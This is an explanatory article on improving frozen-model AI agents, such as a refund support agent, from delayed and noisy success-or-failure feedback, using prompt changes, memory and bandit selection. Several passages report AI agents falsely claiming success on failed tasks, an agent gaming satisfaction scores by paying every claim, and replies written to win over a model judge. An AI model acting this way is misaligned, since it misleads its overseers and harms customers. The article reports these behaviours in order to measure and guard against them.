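# Improving deployed AI systems from success-or-failure feedback without retraining the model

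## What a frozen model can still learn from

A large language model is a program that turns input text into output text using its weights, billions of numbers set during training. After a company deploys a model in a product, the weights often stay the same for months. A frozen model is a language model whose weights do not change while it is in use. The system around it can still improve, because its operators find out which tasks succeeded and can change nearly everything except the weights.

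That system includes the prompt (the standing instructions that precede each request), the tools the model can call, the documents it can search, any notes from earlier work, and the ordinary code that connects them. The model and these parts together are the pipeline. An episode is one complete attempt at a task, from the request to the final result. For many pipelines, the only feedback on an episode is an outcome verdict, a single bit that records success or failure and may arrive days later.

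Suppose an online shop runs a support agent, meaning a pipeline in which the model decides which step to take next. The agent handles 1,000 refund tickets a week. For each one, it reads the customer's message, looks up the order, searches the shop's refund policy, and then pays the refund, refuses it, or hands the case to a person. Days later, the shop learns whether the ticket was resolved. The shop faces the common problem of using these late yes-or-no answers to handle next week's tickets better.

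### Why each task starts from zero

What a customer wrote on Monday affects a frozen model's output on Tuesday only if software includes Monday's text in Tuesday's input. Anthropic describes its Messages API, an interface through which other software calls its Claude models, as stateless by default, so the calling program has to send the full conversation history with every request. VentureBeat quoted the company as saying that in long jobs "each new session begins with no memory of what came before."

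An agent with a frozen model that works out a difficult refund today has to work it out again when the same problem comes back. Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) point out in *Learning on the Job* that the classical remedy, a weight update, is expensive. A weight update trains the model's parameters or a small adapter attached to them. It requires training infrastructure, and each new version has to go through evaluation and safety checks again. It can also damage abilities the model already had.

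Improving a model without retraining it relies on in-context learning, a change in the model's behaviour that comes from its input alone. If a shop adds a line to the prompt saying that December orders have a 60-day return window, the model can apply that rule to the next support ticket, but only while the line stays in the prompt.

### What can change around the model

*A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents* (Gao, Geng and colleagues, 2025) represents an agent system as Π = (Γ, ψ, C, W), where Γ is the control flow, ψ the language model, C the context (prompt and memory) and W the tools. Learning is a function f that takes the current system, the record τ of an episode and the feedback r, and returns a new system, f(Π, τ, r) = Π′. If the model is frozen, learning can change only Γ, C and W. The survey also requires the change to persist, so an instruction that affects only one conversation does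 not count.

The shop has roughly three ways to use this freedom. It can choose among existing configurations, each a particular setting of the pipeline, such as a prompt, a model and a set of tools. It can create a new configuration by rewriting the prompt or the code. Or it can fill a memory store, which is text kept outside the model and retrieved into its context in later episodes, so that a ticket about a damaged parcel brings up what happened with earlier damaged parcels. Some systems combine several of these. In *EvoTest* (2025), a second agent reads the transcript of each attempt and then revises the whole configuration. According to the paper, most agents keep the settings their designers gave them at deployment.

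### The loop

Most methods in this field are versions of one cycle. For the refund agent it would go like this:

1. Run. The agent handles tickets under its current configuration, and the pipeline records every step.
2. Receive an outcome. Verdicts arrive over the following days, and the shop matches each one to the transcript it belongs to.
3. Propose a change. A person or a language model reads the transcripts and drafts something: a new line in the prompt, a repaired tool, a lesson for the memory store.
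4. Test the change. The shop runs the old and new versions on comparable tickets and compares the results.
5. Keep it or discard it, and go back to the first step.

Some memory systems shorten the cycle. The one Tablan and colleagues used writes a lesson after an episode ends, and the lesson can affect the next attempt without a separate trial first.

A capable model can make its own instructions worse by revising them without seeing any outcomes. In *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) had six models rewrite skills, which are documents of expert instructions that an agent loads for relevant tasks, thirty times in a row. The models were told to find problems and improve the text, but had no task, result or judgement to go by. Agents built on the same models then used the rewritten skills on SkillsBench, a set of 87 tasks with automatic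 checks. The average pass rate fell by 7.1 percentage points after the first rewrite and by 14.6 after the thirtieth, and all six agents ended up performing worse.

Guo and colleagues also examined which of the expert's points were lost. They asked each model to write ten skills from the topic alone and checked which of those points appeared in them. Of the points that appeared in none of the ten, only 23.1% survived thirty rewrites, compared with 84.2% of the points that appeared in all ten. The shop would be most at risk of losing its own unusual rules, like the 60-day window, because no model would guess them.

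An outcome signal alone does not make the loop work, though. In *The Resolution Hypothesis*, Zeng, Lan and colleagues (2026) collected 100 candidate skills for Terminal-Bench, a benchmark for coding agents, and measured how good each one was by running it many times. Choosing between two candidates based on one run per task picked the better one 49.7% of the time, no better than chance. Agents' results vary from run to run, and this variation hid the differences between candidates. The shop has more data than that, but still a limited amount. If two prompts both resolve 70% of tickets and each gets 500 tickets a week, chance alone will put their measured rates three or more points apart in about three weeks out of ten.

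### Grades of feedback

An outcome verdict is the least informative kind of feedback about success, and deployments sometimes produce more informative feedback. The table shows what the shop might receive after a ticket goes wrong.

| Grade | Example | What stays unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome verdict | Not resolved | What the mistake was, and what would have worked |
| Numerical score | The customer gives 2 out of 5 | Which part of the handling cost the points |
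| Diagnostic text | "The agent counted from the order date, not the delivery date" | Whether fixing that would have been enough |
| Correction | The steps a human colleague took to settle the case | Why they were right, and which other tickets they fit |

A correction is the right answer or action sequence, supplied after a failed episode. A score can carry more detail than a verdict, but averaging can discard that detail. Zhao (2026), in *Predict Before You Modify*, observes that aggregate scores may hide distinctions between failures that need different repairs. For example, two prompts can both resolve 70% of tickets while one fails on dates and the other on partial refunds.

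Tablan and colleagues measured how much the grade matters in a setting close to the refund desk. Their agent served simulated bank customers and had to find the rules in about 700 policy documents. It attempted each of 97 tasks four times. The gain is the system's success rate with accumulated experience minus that of a stateless baseline, the same system with nothing carried over between episodes. With the model Mistral Large, the baseline succeeded in 6.4% of attempts. Learning from verdicts raised that to 10.3%, a gain of 3.9 points (95% interval 0.8 to 7.2). When failures also came with corrections, the rate was 17.0%.

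The difference makes sense because an agent told only that it had failed could write lessons warning against what it had tried, but had no way to know what to recommend instead. Employees of the company that makes the memory system ran each condition only once, so the ordering of the results is more reliable than the exact figures.

Their evaluator also delivered every verdict promptly and correctly, as they acknowledge, and real feedback is rarely this good. It is sparse, because a ticket may involve a dozen steps and yield only one success-or-failure result. It is also delayed, so the agent may repeat a bad refusal 200 times before the shop hears about it. Much of the feedback never arrives, and what is missing is unlikely to be random, since an annoyed customer may complain or just shop elsewhere. Some of it is wrong, since a customer can be furious about a refusal that followed the policy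 exactly. An agent that paid every claim would score very well on customer satisfaction. This is a simple case of reward hacking, which means raising a measured score in ways that defeat the purpose of the measure.

Removing failures from the feedback would probably hurt more than removing successes. *Rethinking Self-Evolving Agent Skills* (2026) reports 42 runs in which models revised skills after seeing only successful episodes, only failed ones, or both. Of the 11 revised skills that passed validation, nine came from runs with both, two from runs with only failures, and none from runs with only successes.

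### Bandit feedback and credit assignment

Even a perfectly accurate verdict leaves two gaps. The first is that it covers only the option the agent tried. When the shop handles a ticket with prompt A, it learns how prompt A did but not how prompt B would have done on the same ticket. This is called bandit feedback, because a gambler choosing among slot machines ("one-armed bandits") sees only the result of the arm they pull.

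Web companies worked on this problem long before language models. *A Contextual-Bandit Approach to Personalized News Article Recommendation* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2010) treated each story that Yahoo might feature on its front page as an option, or "arm", and each click as a payoff of 1. The algorithm had to divide its traffic between exploiting the story that looked best and exploring others that might be better. In a test on a log of more than 33 million events, the paper's method, which used information about each visitor, drew 12.5% more clicks than a standard bandit algorithm that did not.

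The usual measure is regret, the number of extra failures a learner has compared with the best fixed choice in hindsight. (Li and colleagues use a stricter comparison, with the best choice for each visitor.) If prompt A resolves 75% of tickets and prompt B 65%, then sending 300 tickets to B resolves about 30 fewer than sending them to A. The shop might still accept that loss for a week, since otherwise it would never find out which prompt was better.

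A learner told only that its answer is wrong can need more rounds of feedback than one given the right answer. *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited* (Braverman, Livni and colleagues, 2026) studies an idealised learner that proposes a rule, receives a case the rule gets wrong, and tries again. If the right answer comes with each case, the learner needs on the order of d rounds, where d measures how complex the set of possible rules is. If users only flag the answer as wrong, the number can rise to the order of d × k × log k, where k is the number of possible answers. With two possible answers, the flag is as good as a correction because ruling out one leaves the other. So if the refund agent could only approve or refuse, it could infer the right action from a reliable "wrong", but with twelve possible actions it could rule out only one.

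The other gap is within the episode, where the agent must work out which decisions caused the outcome. This is called credit assignment. Say the agent misreads a delivery date at step two, finds the wrong policy at step five and refuses the refund at step nine. The failure shows up at the refusal, but the agent would be wrong to learn to refuse less often. After a success, an agent may likewise credit whatever it did last. To prevent this, Tablan and colleagues gave their agent a list of the actions that had changed the customer's account in each successful episode. When a failure came with a correction, they also gave it a comparison between its own actions and the right ones.

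### Learning beforehand and learning on the job

The shop could do all its learning before launch, on last year's tickets. In *Coarse Intent, Fine Physics* (2026), for example, an agent running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra played five unscored learning episodes, during which it could keep notes and reusable procedures. The researchers then froze its workspace and started every test episode from the same snapshot, so the agent couldn't carry lessons from one test to the next. Learning before launch makes measurement easier and keeps mistakes away from customers. Its weakness is concept drift, a change in the environment that makes earlier lessons wrong. When the shop shortens its return window in March, an agent whose prompt was tuned on last year's tickets will keep applying the old window.

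Learning during deployment can adapt to such changes, but the evidence is messier. Braverman and colleagues note that much of learning theory assumes tasks that do not depend on the learner's current model, whereas users of a deployed system react to the answers it gave. Complaints about January's prompt record that prompt's faults, which may differ from those of May's prompt.

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Learn Now, Use Next, Trust Later* that many methods wait for an episode to finish before learning from it. Their StepLearn system draws rules from individual steps and uses them immediately, but the rules must meet a separate standard before it relies on them in future episodes. This could help the refund agent when a tool returns an error halfway through a ticket, but it could not make a verdict that is still days away arrive sooner.

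### Retrying a task and carrying lessons to the next one

"Improvement" in this literature can mean that an agent eventually solves a problem it first failed, or that it does better on new problems. *Learning to Self-Evolve* (2026) separates methods that spend extra effort on a single problem from methods that accumulate experience and apply it to new ones, and *A Survey of Agentic Reasoning for Large Language Models* (2026) makes much the same distinction. A coding agent can often retry until its tests pass, before anyone sees the result. The refund agent mostly can't, since the customer has already read the refusal, so it needs to learn lessons it can apply to later requests.

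Transfer to new tasks is harder to show. In the banking experiment by Tablan and colleagues, agents improved when they repeated a task. But on their first attempt at each task they did no better than the baseline, even though the store already held lessons from other tasks. Tablan and colleagues attribute this to the benchmark, in which each task depends on a separate rule.

*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) set the pattern for agents that learn by retrying a task. After a failed attempt, a language model reads the transcript and the failure signal and writes a short reflection on what went wrong. The agent gets the most recent reflections, usually one to three, as extra input on its next try. In one household task from the text-based game ALFWorld, the agent had to examine a mug under a desk lamp and failed because it looked for the mug first. The model then wrote that the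 agent should start at the desk with the lamp, and the second attempt succeeded.

The Reflexion agent completed 130 of 134 such tasks over 12 rounds of attempts, while the same agent without reflections stopped improving between the sixth and seventh rounds. The 130 includes every task the agent solved on any attempt, so it is weak evidence of how the agent would do on a new task. On WebShop, a simulated shopping site, the reflections did not help, and Shinn and colleagues stopped after four rounds.

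The method also depended heavily on accurate verdicts. For programming problems, the agent wrote its own tests and treated a pass as success. On a set of 50 hard Rust problems, the base model solved 60% and the full method solved 68%. Reflection without the tests solved only 52%, because the agent could not tell when its code was already correct and made harmful changes to it. On another benchmark, MBPP, 16.3% of the Python programs that passed the agent's tests were wrong, and the method scored 77.1%, compared with 80.1% for plain GPT-4.

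In *Voyager*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2023) sought lessons that an agent could reuse in later tasks. Their agent played the building game Minecraft using GPT-4, which they could query but not retrain. It wrote small programs to carry out tasks, ran them, and revised them based on error messages and the results in the game. Once a second copy of GPT-4 judged a task complete, the agent saved the program in a skill library. It could then retrieve the program for similar tasks or build it into larger programs.

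To test the library, Wang and colleagues moved the agent to a new world with an empty inventory and gave it three attempts at each of four unfamiliar tasks. With the library, it succeeded every time, after an average of 18 to 21 rounds of prompting depending on the task. Without the library, it needed an average of 26 to 36 rounds and failed one of its three attempts at making a diamond pickaxe. AutoGPT, a different agent, had solved none of the four tasks on its own. When given the library, it solved three of them at least once.

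## Choosing a success signal and knowing how much it tells

The refund agent can learn only from what the shop records about its tickets. The shop can't directly observe whether a customer's problem is solved, so it has to pick a recorded event that usually goes with success, such as a thumbs-up or a ticket that stays closed. That choice affects how many tickets the shop needs to tell a better prompt from a worse one, and sometimes whether it can tell them apart at all.

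### Defining success and joining it to the episode

Suppose the agent handles a claim correctly, but the payment provider is down and the customer gets no money. The method in *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (Rosset, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) would give this case a process score and an outcome label. The process score rates how well the agent carried out the steps, ignoring obstacles outside its control. The outcome label records whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. Because of the outage, the ticket fails on outcome but not on process. An agent that buys the right product but adds a warranty nobody asked for also fails on outcome.

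The outcome shows the shop whether customers are getting what they need, but the process score is a better guide to whether the prompt needs work. Telling the two kinds of failure apart takes effort. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) sorts recorded failures into genuine agent failures, successes that the checker rejected, tasks no agent could have completed, and cases the evidence cannot settle. Two models from different companies independently labelled 150 recorded runs and disagreed about the verdict or the category on 74.

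How success is defined and checked can affect the measured success rate more than most prompt changes would. On WebVoyager, a set of web-browsing tasks, an agent called Fara-7B had a success rate of 74.6% under the benchmark's own judge and 37.9% under a stricter verifier that Rosset and colleagues built.

The shop then has to match each result to the episode that produced it. Every episode needs an identifier that stays with the ticket, along with a saved copy of the configuration, the text the model received and the actions it took. Otherwise a complaint that arrives in March about a January refusal may count against the March prompt. The shop also needs a rule for repeat contacts. Without one, if a customer writes three times about one parcel and the agent closes the ticket each time, the log would show three successes.

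### Comparing the signals

| Signal | Main error | Delay | Coverage | Easiest way to game it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automated test, such as "the payment went through" | Misses whatever it doesn't test | Seconds | Tasks with a checkable end state | Satisfy the test without solving the problem |
| Ticket stays closed for 14 days | Customers who give up look satisfied | Two weeks | Nearly all tickets | Make reopening difficult |
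| User rating | The people who respond are unrepresentative | Minutes to days | Often a few percent | Pay every claim |
| Model acting as judge | Accepts a convincing account of failed work | Seconds | All tickets | Write for the judge |

Code is usually a more accurate judge than a model when it can read the final state. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a coded checker and a model judge with human verdicts on 120 computer tasks. The checker agreed with people on 113 tasks and the model on 95, even though both used the same checklist. The checker could inspect the exact state of the application, while the model had to infer it from partial evidence. At the refund desk, code can confirm that a refund was paid but can't easily confirm that the customer was entitled to it.

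*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies, also found that different checkers tend to err in different directions. Programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers written in an unexpected form. In one audit of 226,000 rejected responses, 38.5% were correct. Software tests err more often by accepting programs that would fail on an untested case. Model judges are usually too lenient, though some are too strict. On MATH-500, a set of maths problems, one model judge passed 33.6% of the wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, while a rule-based checker passed no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of the right ones. Model judges also make overlapping mistakes, so polling nine leading models gave only about as much information as two independent votes.

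The agent's own report is a poor substitute for any of these signals. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) counted how often agents claimed success on tasks they had failed. In customer-service simulations, they did so in 3% of failures in one domain and 45% to 48% in others. Model judges were bad at catching these false claims. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, none scored above 0.65 on the customer-service tasks, while simple classifiers based on word frequencies reached 0.83. However, the classifiers need labelled examples from the same kind of work.

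Tablan and colleagues suggest three ways to judge success: a customer confirms the solution, a later check passes, or a human reviewer signs off. The refund shop would probably do best to use "stays closed" as its main signal and have staff grade a small random sample of tickets by hand. The sample shows how often the main signal is wrong, which matters for the calculations below.

### When only some users respond

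Few people leave ratings. In *Reading Between the Lines* (2025), users of Cider Chat, an assistant for software developers, rated about 0.6% of turns, spread over 2% of conversations. The researchers could assess about 67% of conversations by instead analysing the sentiment of users' follow-up messages. A shop could similarly analyse customer messages such as "I already told you this".

A small random sample would be fine, but the people who rate a service are not a random sample of its users. Suppose 800 of 1,000 tickets succeed, and 2% of satisfied customers and 20% of dissatisfied ones leave a rating. The shop then receives 16 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down, which gives a measured success rate of 29% when the true rate is 80%. In general, the odds that a rating is positive equal the true odds of success multiplied by the satisfied customers' response rate divided by the dissatisfied customers'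 rate, which is one tenth here.

*Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback* (Morandi and Viswanathan, 2026) cites a deployed system whose ratings implied 34% quality, while a corrected estimate was 83%. That gap would arise if users rated failures about nine times as often as successes. Failures may not be overrepresented in every system's ratings. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) reports that about three-quarters of the thumbs ratings from Claude users in October and November 2024 were positive. The paper cautions that users who chose to respond may differ from the rest, but it treats trends within the ratings as informative.

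You can't tell from ratings alone how large the bias is. The shop would also get 16 thumbs up and 40 thumbs down if only 286 of the 1,000 tickets had succeeded and 5.6% of customers had responded regardless of the outcome. More ratings of the same kind wouldn't show which explanation is correct.

Morandi and Viswanathan correct part of the problem by grouping interactions into topics. They estimate the quality q_c of each topic c and weight it by π_c, the topic's share of all traffic, so overall quality is Q = Σ π_c q_c. If complaints about late parcels make up 10% of tickets but 60% of ratings, they get a weight of 10% in Q. This weighting doesn't correct bias within a topic, where unhappy customers may still respond more often. Correcting that bias requires outside assumptions about response rates.

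The method was tested on sparse ratings simulated from a public dataset, with GPT-4's scores standing in for true quality. With the method's assumptions, the estimates came within 4 to 13 percentage points of the truth. Without them, the same kind of model missed by 22 to 33 points, and the plain average of the ratings missed by 25 to 43. Morandi and Viswanathan argue that an operator can learn what it needs from its own thumbs-up and thumbs-down counts, but those counts depend on who responds as well as on quality. Grading 200 randomly chosen tickets by hand is less elegant but may work better. If the true success rate is 80%, the estimate will be within about 5.5 points of it 95% of the time.

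### How much one verdict tells

A yes-or-no verdict carries at most one bit of information, and it carries that much only when success and failure are equally likely. With a success rate of p, the average information per verdict is

H(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p).

The banking agent that Tablan and colleagues tested succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, so each verdict carried about 0.34 bit on average. A success carried almost 4 bits because it was surprising, while a failure carried about 0.1 bit because it was expected. An agent that nearly always fails therefore learns little from another failure, which partly explains why corrections helped the banking agent more than verdicts did.

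Comparing two configurations takes many verdicts even when success is common. The approximate number of episodes needed for each one is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)².

The 1.96 caps the chance of declaring a difference when none exists at 5%, and the 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real difference at 80%. To tell a 60% success rate from 65%, the shop needs about 1,470 tickets per prompt, which takes about three weeks with 1,000 tickets a week split evenly. Detecting a jump from 60% to 70% takes only about 350 tickets per prompt, or less than a week. Detecting a one-point improvement would take about 37,500 per prompt, or a year and a half of traffic.

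These figures assume independent episodes, but repeated attempts at the same task are not independent. Tablan and colleagues ran 388 conversations per condition, four attempts at each of 97 tasks. If the attempts had been independent, the baseline would have passed both of any two attempts at the same task about 0.4% of the time. It did so 3.8% of the time, because a few tasks were easy for it and most were too hard. With that much correlation, the 388 attempts give about as much information about the overall success rate as 144 independent ones. Tablan and colleagues allowed for this by treating the task, not the attempt, as the unit of sampling. The shop would need to do the same if one courier's broken tracking page produced 200 nearly identical tickets.

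### What wrong verdicts cost

Wrong verdicts shrink the difference between two configurations. Call α the share of failed episodes that the shop records as successes, and β the share of successful episodes that it records as failures. If the true success rate is p, the recorded rate q has two parts, the real successes that survive and the failures that slip in:

q = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p) = α + (1 − α − β)p.

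For two prompts with the same error rates, α cancels when one recorded rate is subtracted from the other:

q₂ − q₁ = (1 − α − β)(p₂ − p₁).

The factor 1 − α − β is Youden's index, or J. If 10% of failures count as successes and 10% of successes count as failures, J is 0.8. True success rates of 60% and 65% then appear as 58% and 62%, and the shop needs about 2,350 tickets per prompt instead of 1,470. The number of tickets needed grows roughly with 1/J², so it rises quickly as the judge gets less accurate.

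Rosset and colleagues compared three model judges with human labels on 140 runs by a web-browsing agent. The last column below applies the sample-size formula to the error rates they measured.

| Judge | False successes (α) | False failures (β) | J | Episodes per prompt to tell 60% from 65% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager's judge | 45% | 24% | 0.31 | 15,000 |
| WebJudge | 22% | 33% | 0.45 | 7,700 |
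| Universal Verifier | 1% | 32% | 0.67 | 3,400 |

The researchers who reported these results built the Universal Verifier themselves and developed it against these same runs. On 106 other runs, which outside annotators labelled, its J was slightly lower, at 0.61. A newer model doesn't necessarily make a better judge. Moving WebJudge to GPT-5.2 cut its false successes from 22% to 7% but raised its false failures from 33% to 57%, so J fell to 0.36. The human labels are also uncertain. Annotators changed about 17% of their outcome judgements after reading the Universal Verifier's reasoning, nearly always from success to failure.

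If the shop knows α and β from its hand-graded sample, it can recover the true rate as p = (q − α)/J, which turns a recorded 58% back into 60%. But dividing by J enlarges the random error by the same factor as the gap, so the shop still needs the 2,350 tickets.

False successes do the most damage when real successes are rare. If the banking agent's verdicts had the same 10% error rates, about 62% of its recorded successes would really be failures. A system that saved a lesson from every recorded success would then take most of its lessons from failures.

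All of this assumes that the judge's errors don't depend on the prompt. Suppose prompt A succeeds on 65% of tickets and prompt B on 60%, but B writes such reassuring replies that the judge accepts 30% of its failures, compared with 10% of A's. If the judge also rejects 10% of each prompt's successes, the shop would record success rates of 62% for A and 66% for B. Collecting more tickets would make the shop more confident in the wrong ranking. To catch this, it has to hand-grade some tickets from each prompt separately.

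In studies that update a model's weights, the harm from wrong verdicts depends heavily on the kind of error. Gupta and Joshi describe one training run in which reversing the verdicts on 40% of questions lowered a model's final MATH-500 score only from 75.9% to 72.0%. Errors that a model can learn to trigger did far more harm, sometimes destroying its performance. *Rate or Fate?* (2026), a mathematical analysis of such training, finds that learning slows as J falls and stops when J reaches zero. If J is negative, training moves the model towards wrong answers.

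### Late results

A reopened ticket is a known failure, but a ticket that hasn't reopened may still do so. If 40% of tickets eventually fail and half of those reopen within three days, then after three days the shop would measure 80% success for a prompt whose true rate is 60%. The new prompt would seem 20 points better than last month's, whose tickets have been fully observed, even if the two were equally good. The shop can avoid this by giving every ticket the same waiting period and running both prompts over the same weeks.

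How long to wait depends on the signal. *Delay Complexity Dimension* (2026) examined a log of about 16 million advertising clicks, some of which led to a purchase or other conversion up to 30 days later. After 12 hours, the log held about 0.35 bit of information per click about whether a conversion would ever happen. After 30 days, it held about 0.75 bit, nearly the maximum possible. A shorter wait gives faster but weaker evidence, and the shop can use its old tickets to plot how much information it would gain by waiting longer.

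Delay does less harm when it doesn't depend on the result. *Certified Adaptive Refresh* (2026) proves that one kind of statistical monitor keeps its guarantee with late labels under that condition, and notes that the proof fails if bad results take longer to arrive than good ones. *Designing Service Systems from Textual Evidence* (2026) tested a method that combined cheap scores from a model judge with human audits that came back after random delays. The method could keep trying options while audits were pending, but it could use only returned audits to decide when to stop. It picked the best option in all 60 trials.

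At the refund desk, how long a case takes to close is almost certainly linked to its outcome. Simple approvals close within hours, while disputes take weeks. An agent that updates itself on Tuesday from Monday's finished cases is therefore learning from a sample with too many easy tickets.

In a fair test of learning from delayed feedback, the system must predict or act using only what it would have known at the time. *LARC* (Zou and Donz, 2026) did this by replaying 3,321 continuous-integration jobs from two Python libraries, NumPy and pandas. These jobs are the automatic builds and tests that software projects run on proposed changes. The system had to predict whether each job would end in success, failure, cancellation or something else.

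The system made each prediction at the job's recorded start time and received the answer only at the recorded completion time. When one job started at the moment another finished, the system made the prediction before receiving the answer. It also saved the exact prompt it had used for each prediction. When the answer arrived, it learned from that saved prompt, because a new one might have contained results from jobs that finished in between. Delayed feedback therefore requires storage for the waiting records, and one run stopped because they had outgrown the space set aside for them.

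The system learned by updating a small adapter attached to a frozen model, which counts as a weight update under the definition used here. Learning from the results as they arrived made its predictions worse. Its error, where zero is perfect, was 0.181 when it kept learning and 0.127 when it was left as it was before the replay. A mixture of four simple predictors, including one that repeated the last result of the same job, scored 0.102. The mixture received the same late results, so lateness alone can't explain the failure.

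The start of the pandas replay shows how unrepresentative early results can be. The first eight results were all "something else", and so were the next three, though that category made up only 6% of the pandas jobs. Of the 37 jobs that started next, 24 succeeded and 13 ended in cancellation, and the predictions for them were worse than if the system had learned nothing. Zou and Donz attribute this only partly to the delay. In all three training runs, the first update also raised the error on the results it was learning from, which suggests that the step was too large.

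A system also has to match a late result to the right lessons. StepLearn, by Zhao and colleagues, credits a success to the relevant rules that existed before the episode began. It counts a failure against those rules only if it detects that the agent was stuck in a loop. Otherwise it treats the failure as inconclusive, since there could be many other causes. Each rule gets at most one verdict per episode, so a ticket with twelve steps can't count as twelve confirmations of the same rule. By default, StepLearn relies on a rule in later episodes only after at least two conclusive trials, with about two-thirds of them in the rule's favour.

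### What richer feedback adds

More detailed feedback can help a great deal when it narrows the choice of what to do next. Ray and Goyal (2026), in *Structured Feedback Improves Repair in an LLM Agent Loop*, built VeriHarness, a system in which a model proposes a plan and separate code accepts or rejects it. They tested it on 50 short text-adventure games, with up to four model calls per game, and varied the feedback the model received after each rejected plan.

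The 14-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-Coder won 14 games when its only feedback was the original error message that a command was not valid at that point. Showing it the rejected command and its place in the plan raised this to 18, and adding a list of up to 12 valid commands raised it to 36. A smaller Llama model won 8, 9 and 29 games under the same three conditions. Writing the same details as ordinary prose worked almost as well as putting them in labelled fields, so the content mattered much more than the format. The large gain from the list fits the theoretical result of Braverman and colleagues, since a list of valid commands rules out nearly every other command.

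Extra attempts did not make up for the missing detail. On 15 of the games, Qwen won four with the plain error message, whether it had four calls or eight. A game engine can list every valid move, but few workplaces have a tool that can list every valid action. The shop's refund tool might offer something similar if it returned "this order qualifies for exchange or store credit" instead of "refund refused". The method also needs a check that catches the mistake. On 15 programming tasks, Qwen's first answers all passed the one visible test, so the loop stopped there each time, although one of the programs was wrong.

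*Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (Tu, Fang and colleagues, 2026) studied feedback over as many as 20 attempts at the same question. Each of eight models received all its earlier answers and the feedback on them. Across six benchmarks in maths, coding and general knowledge, a model's feedback on its own answers raised scores by an average of 5.6% compared with repeated attempts without feedback. Feedback on whether the answer was correct, or test results for code, raised them by 11.1%.

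Those averages overstate what to expect in deployment, because they use each model's best score over the 20 rounds and because some of the gain from correctness feedback comes from eliminating wrong answers. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, models averaged 80.0% without feedback, 81.0% with their own feedback and 99.5% when told whether they were right. Each question has four options, so three rejections leave only the correct one. As with Reflexion's retries, the gain may not carry over to new questions.

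Tu and colleagues also gave two models feedback that stayed the same whatever they answered. On a set of 30 competition maths problems, o4-mini scored 91.1% with its own feedback, 83.3% when always told it was wrong, and 73.3% when always told it was right. Always being told it was right lowered the score more, probably because it gave the model no reason to recheck its answers. GPT-5 mini lost only about two to three points in either case.

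A model's judgement could replace the true verdict only when the judge was good at the task. GPT-5's comments helped GPT-5 mini on those competition problems slightly more than true verdicts did. On a harder maths set, GPT-5 reached 74.5% with comments from GPT-5 mini and 82.8% with true verdicts. On questions that required searching for unfamiliar facts, most models did worse with their own feedback than with none.

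Feedback has to help more than simply trying again. *When Does Execution Feedback Transfer?* (Yao, 2026), a student project at Stanford, compared the two using Countdown puzzles, where a player combines given numbers to reach a target. A very small model got one more try at each of 800 failed attempts. With the most helpful kind of written feedback, which stated the value of its expression and the target, it solved 38. It solved 55 when it instead started fresh, without seeing its old answer or any feedback.

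Feedback copied from a different puzzle led to 30 solutions, so most of the benefit of accurate feedback may have come from having a second try. The results of two smaller repeats were consistent with this. Across all three runs, fresh attempts solved 100 of 1,300 puzzles, while attempts with accurate feedback solved 56. A model with half a billion parameters may be too weak to use such feedback. Yao also notes that knowing how far off a total is doesn't show which operation to change.

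*Does reflective LLM feedback survive a wet-lab-scale label budget?* (2026) also found no benefit in a similar comparison in laboratory science. A language model repeatedly revised a prediction method after seeing results from laboratory assays. Across 36 assays, its revisions ranked candidates no better than random revisions did with the same number of measurements. Improvement was possible, since a separate search found better settings for 32 of the 36. To learn whether written diagnoses help its agent draft better decisions, the shop should compare the agent that uses them with a version that spends the same money on fresh drafts.

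## Choosing among prompts, models and settings by their results

The simplest way to learn from verdicts is to prepare several configurations in advance and send more of the work to those that succeed more often. The shop doesn't need to know why a prompt failed. Suppose it has 3,000 tickets to handle and three prompts for the refund agent. Prompts A, B and C would resolve 50%, 60% and 65% of tickets, but the shop doesn't know these rates.

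Splitting the 3,000 tickets evenly among the three prompts gives 500 + 600 + 650 = 1,750 successes. Sending them all to prompt C would have given 1,950, so the even split causes 200 extra failures, 150 of them from A. Compared with C, A loses an average of 0.15 successes per ticket and B loses 0.05, so sending 200 tickets to A, 800 to B and 2,000 to C would lose only 70 successes.

The shop can get this benefit without being sure which prompt is best. By the earlier sample-size formula, it would need nearly all 3,000 tickets to tell B from C. But it can drop A much sooner, and using the worse of B and C does little harm.

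### Why the shop has to explore

The shop can abandon C too early if it tries each prompt once and from then on uses the one with the best success rate so far. There is a 28% chance that C fails its first ticket while A or B succeeds. C's success rate is then zero, and the rate of a prompt with one success never falls to zero, so the shop never tries C again.

To avoid this, the shop has to keep exploring. It could send a random 10% of tickets to a random prompt forever, but that would cause about 7 extra failures per 1,000 tickets even after the best prompt was obvious. It would do better to explore a lot at first and less as the evidence builds up.

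### Thompson sampling

Thompson sampling does this by keeping two counts for each prompt, its successes s and its failures f. A Beta distribution with parameters 1 + s and 1 + f then describes how plausible each possible success rate is. With no data it is Beta(1, 1), which treats every rate from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After 130 successes and 70 failures, it is a narrow peak near 65%. For each new ticket, the shop does the following:

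1. Draw one random number from each prompt's distribution.
2. Use the prompt with the highest number.
3. When the verdict arrives, add 1 to that prompt's successes or failures.

Here is how the first five tickets might go, with made-up draws and verdicts that arrive at once.

| Ticket | Draws for A, B, C | Prompt used | Verdict | Update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42, 0.77, 0.31 | B | Success | B becomes Beta(2, 1) |
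| 2 | 0.58, 0.81, 0.23 | B | Failure | B becomes Beta(2, 2) |
| 3 | 0.35, 0.49, 0.88 | C | Success | C becomes Beta(2, 1) |
| 4 | 0.91, 0.40, 0.72 | A | Failure | A becomes Beta(1, 2) |
| 5 | 0.22, 0.55, 0.79 | C | Success | C becomes Beta(3, 1) |

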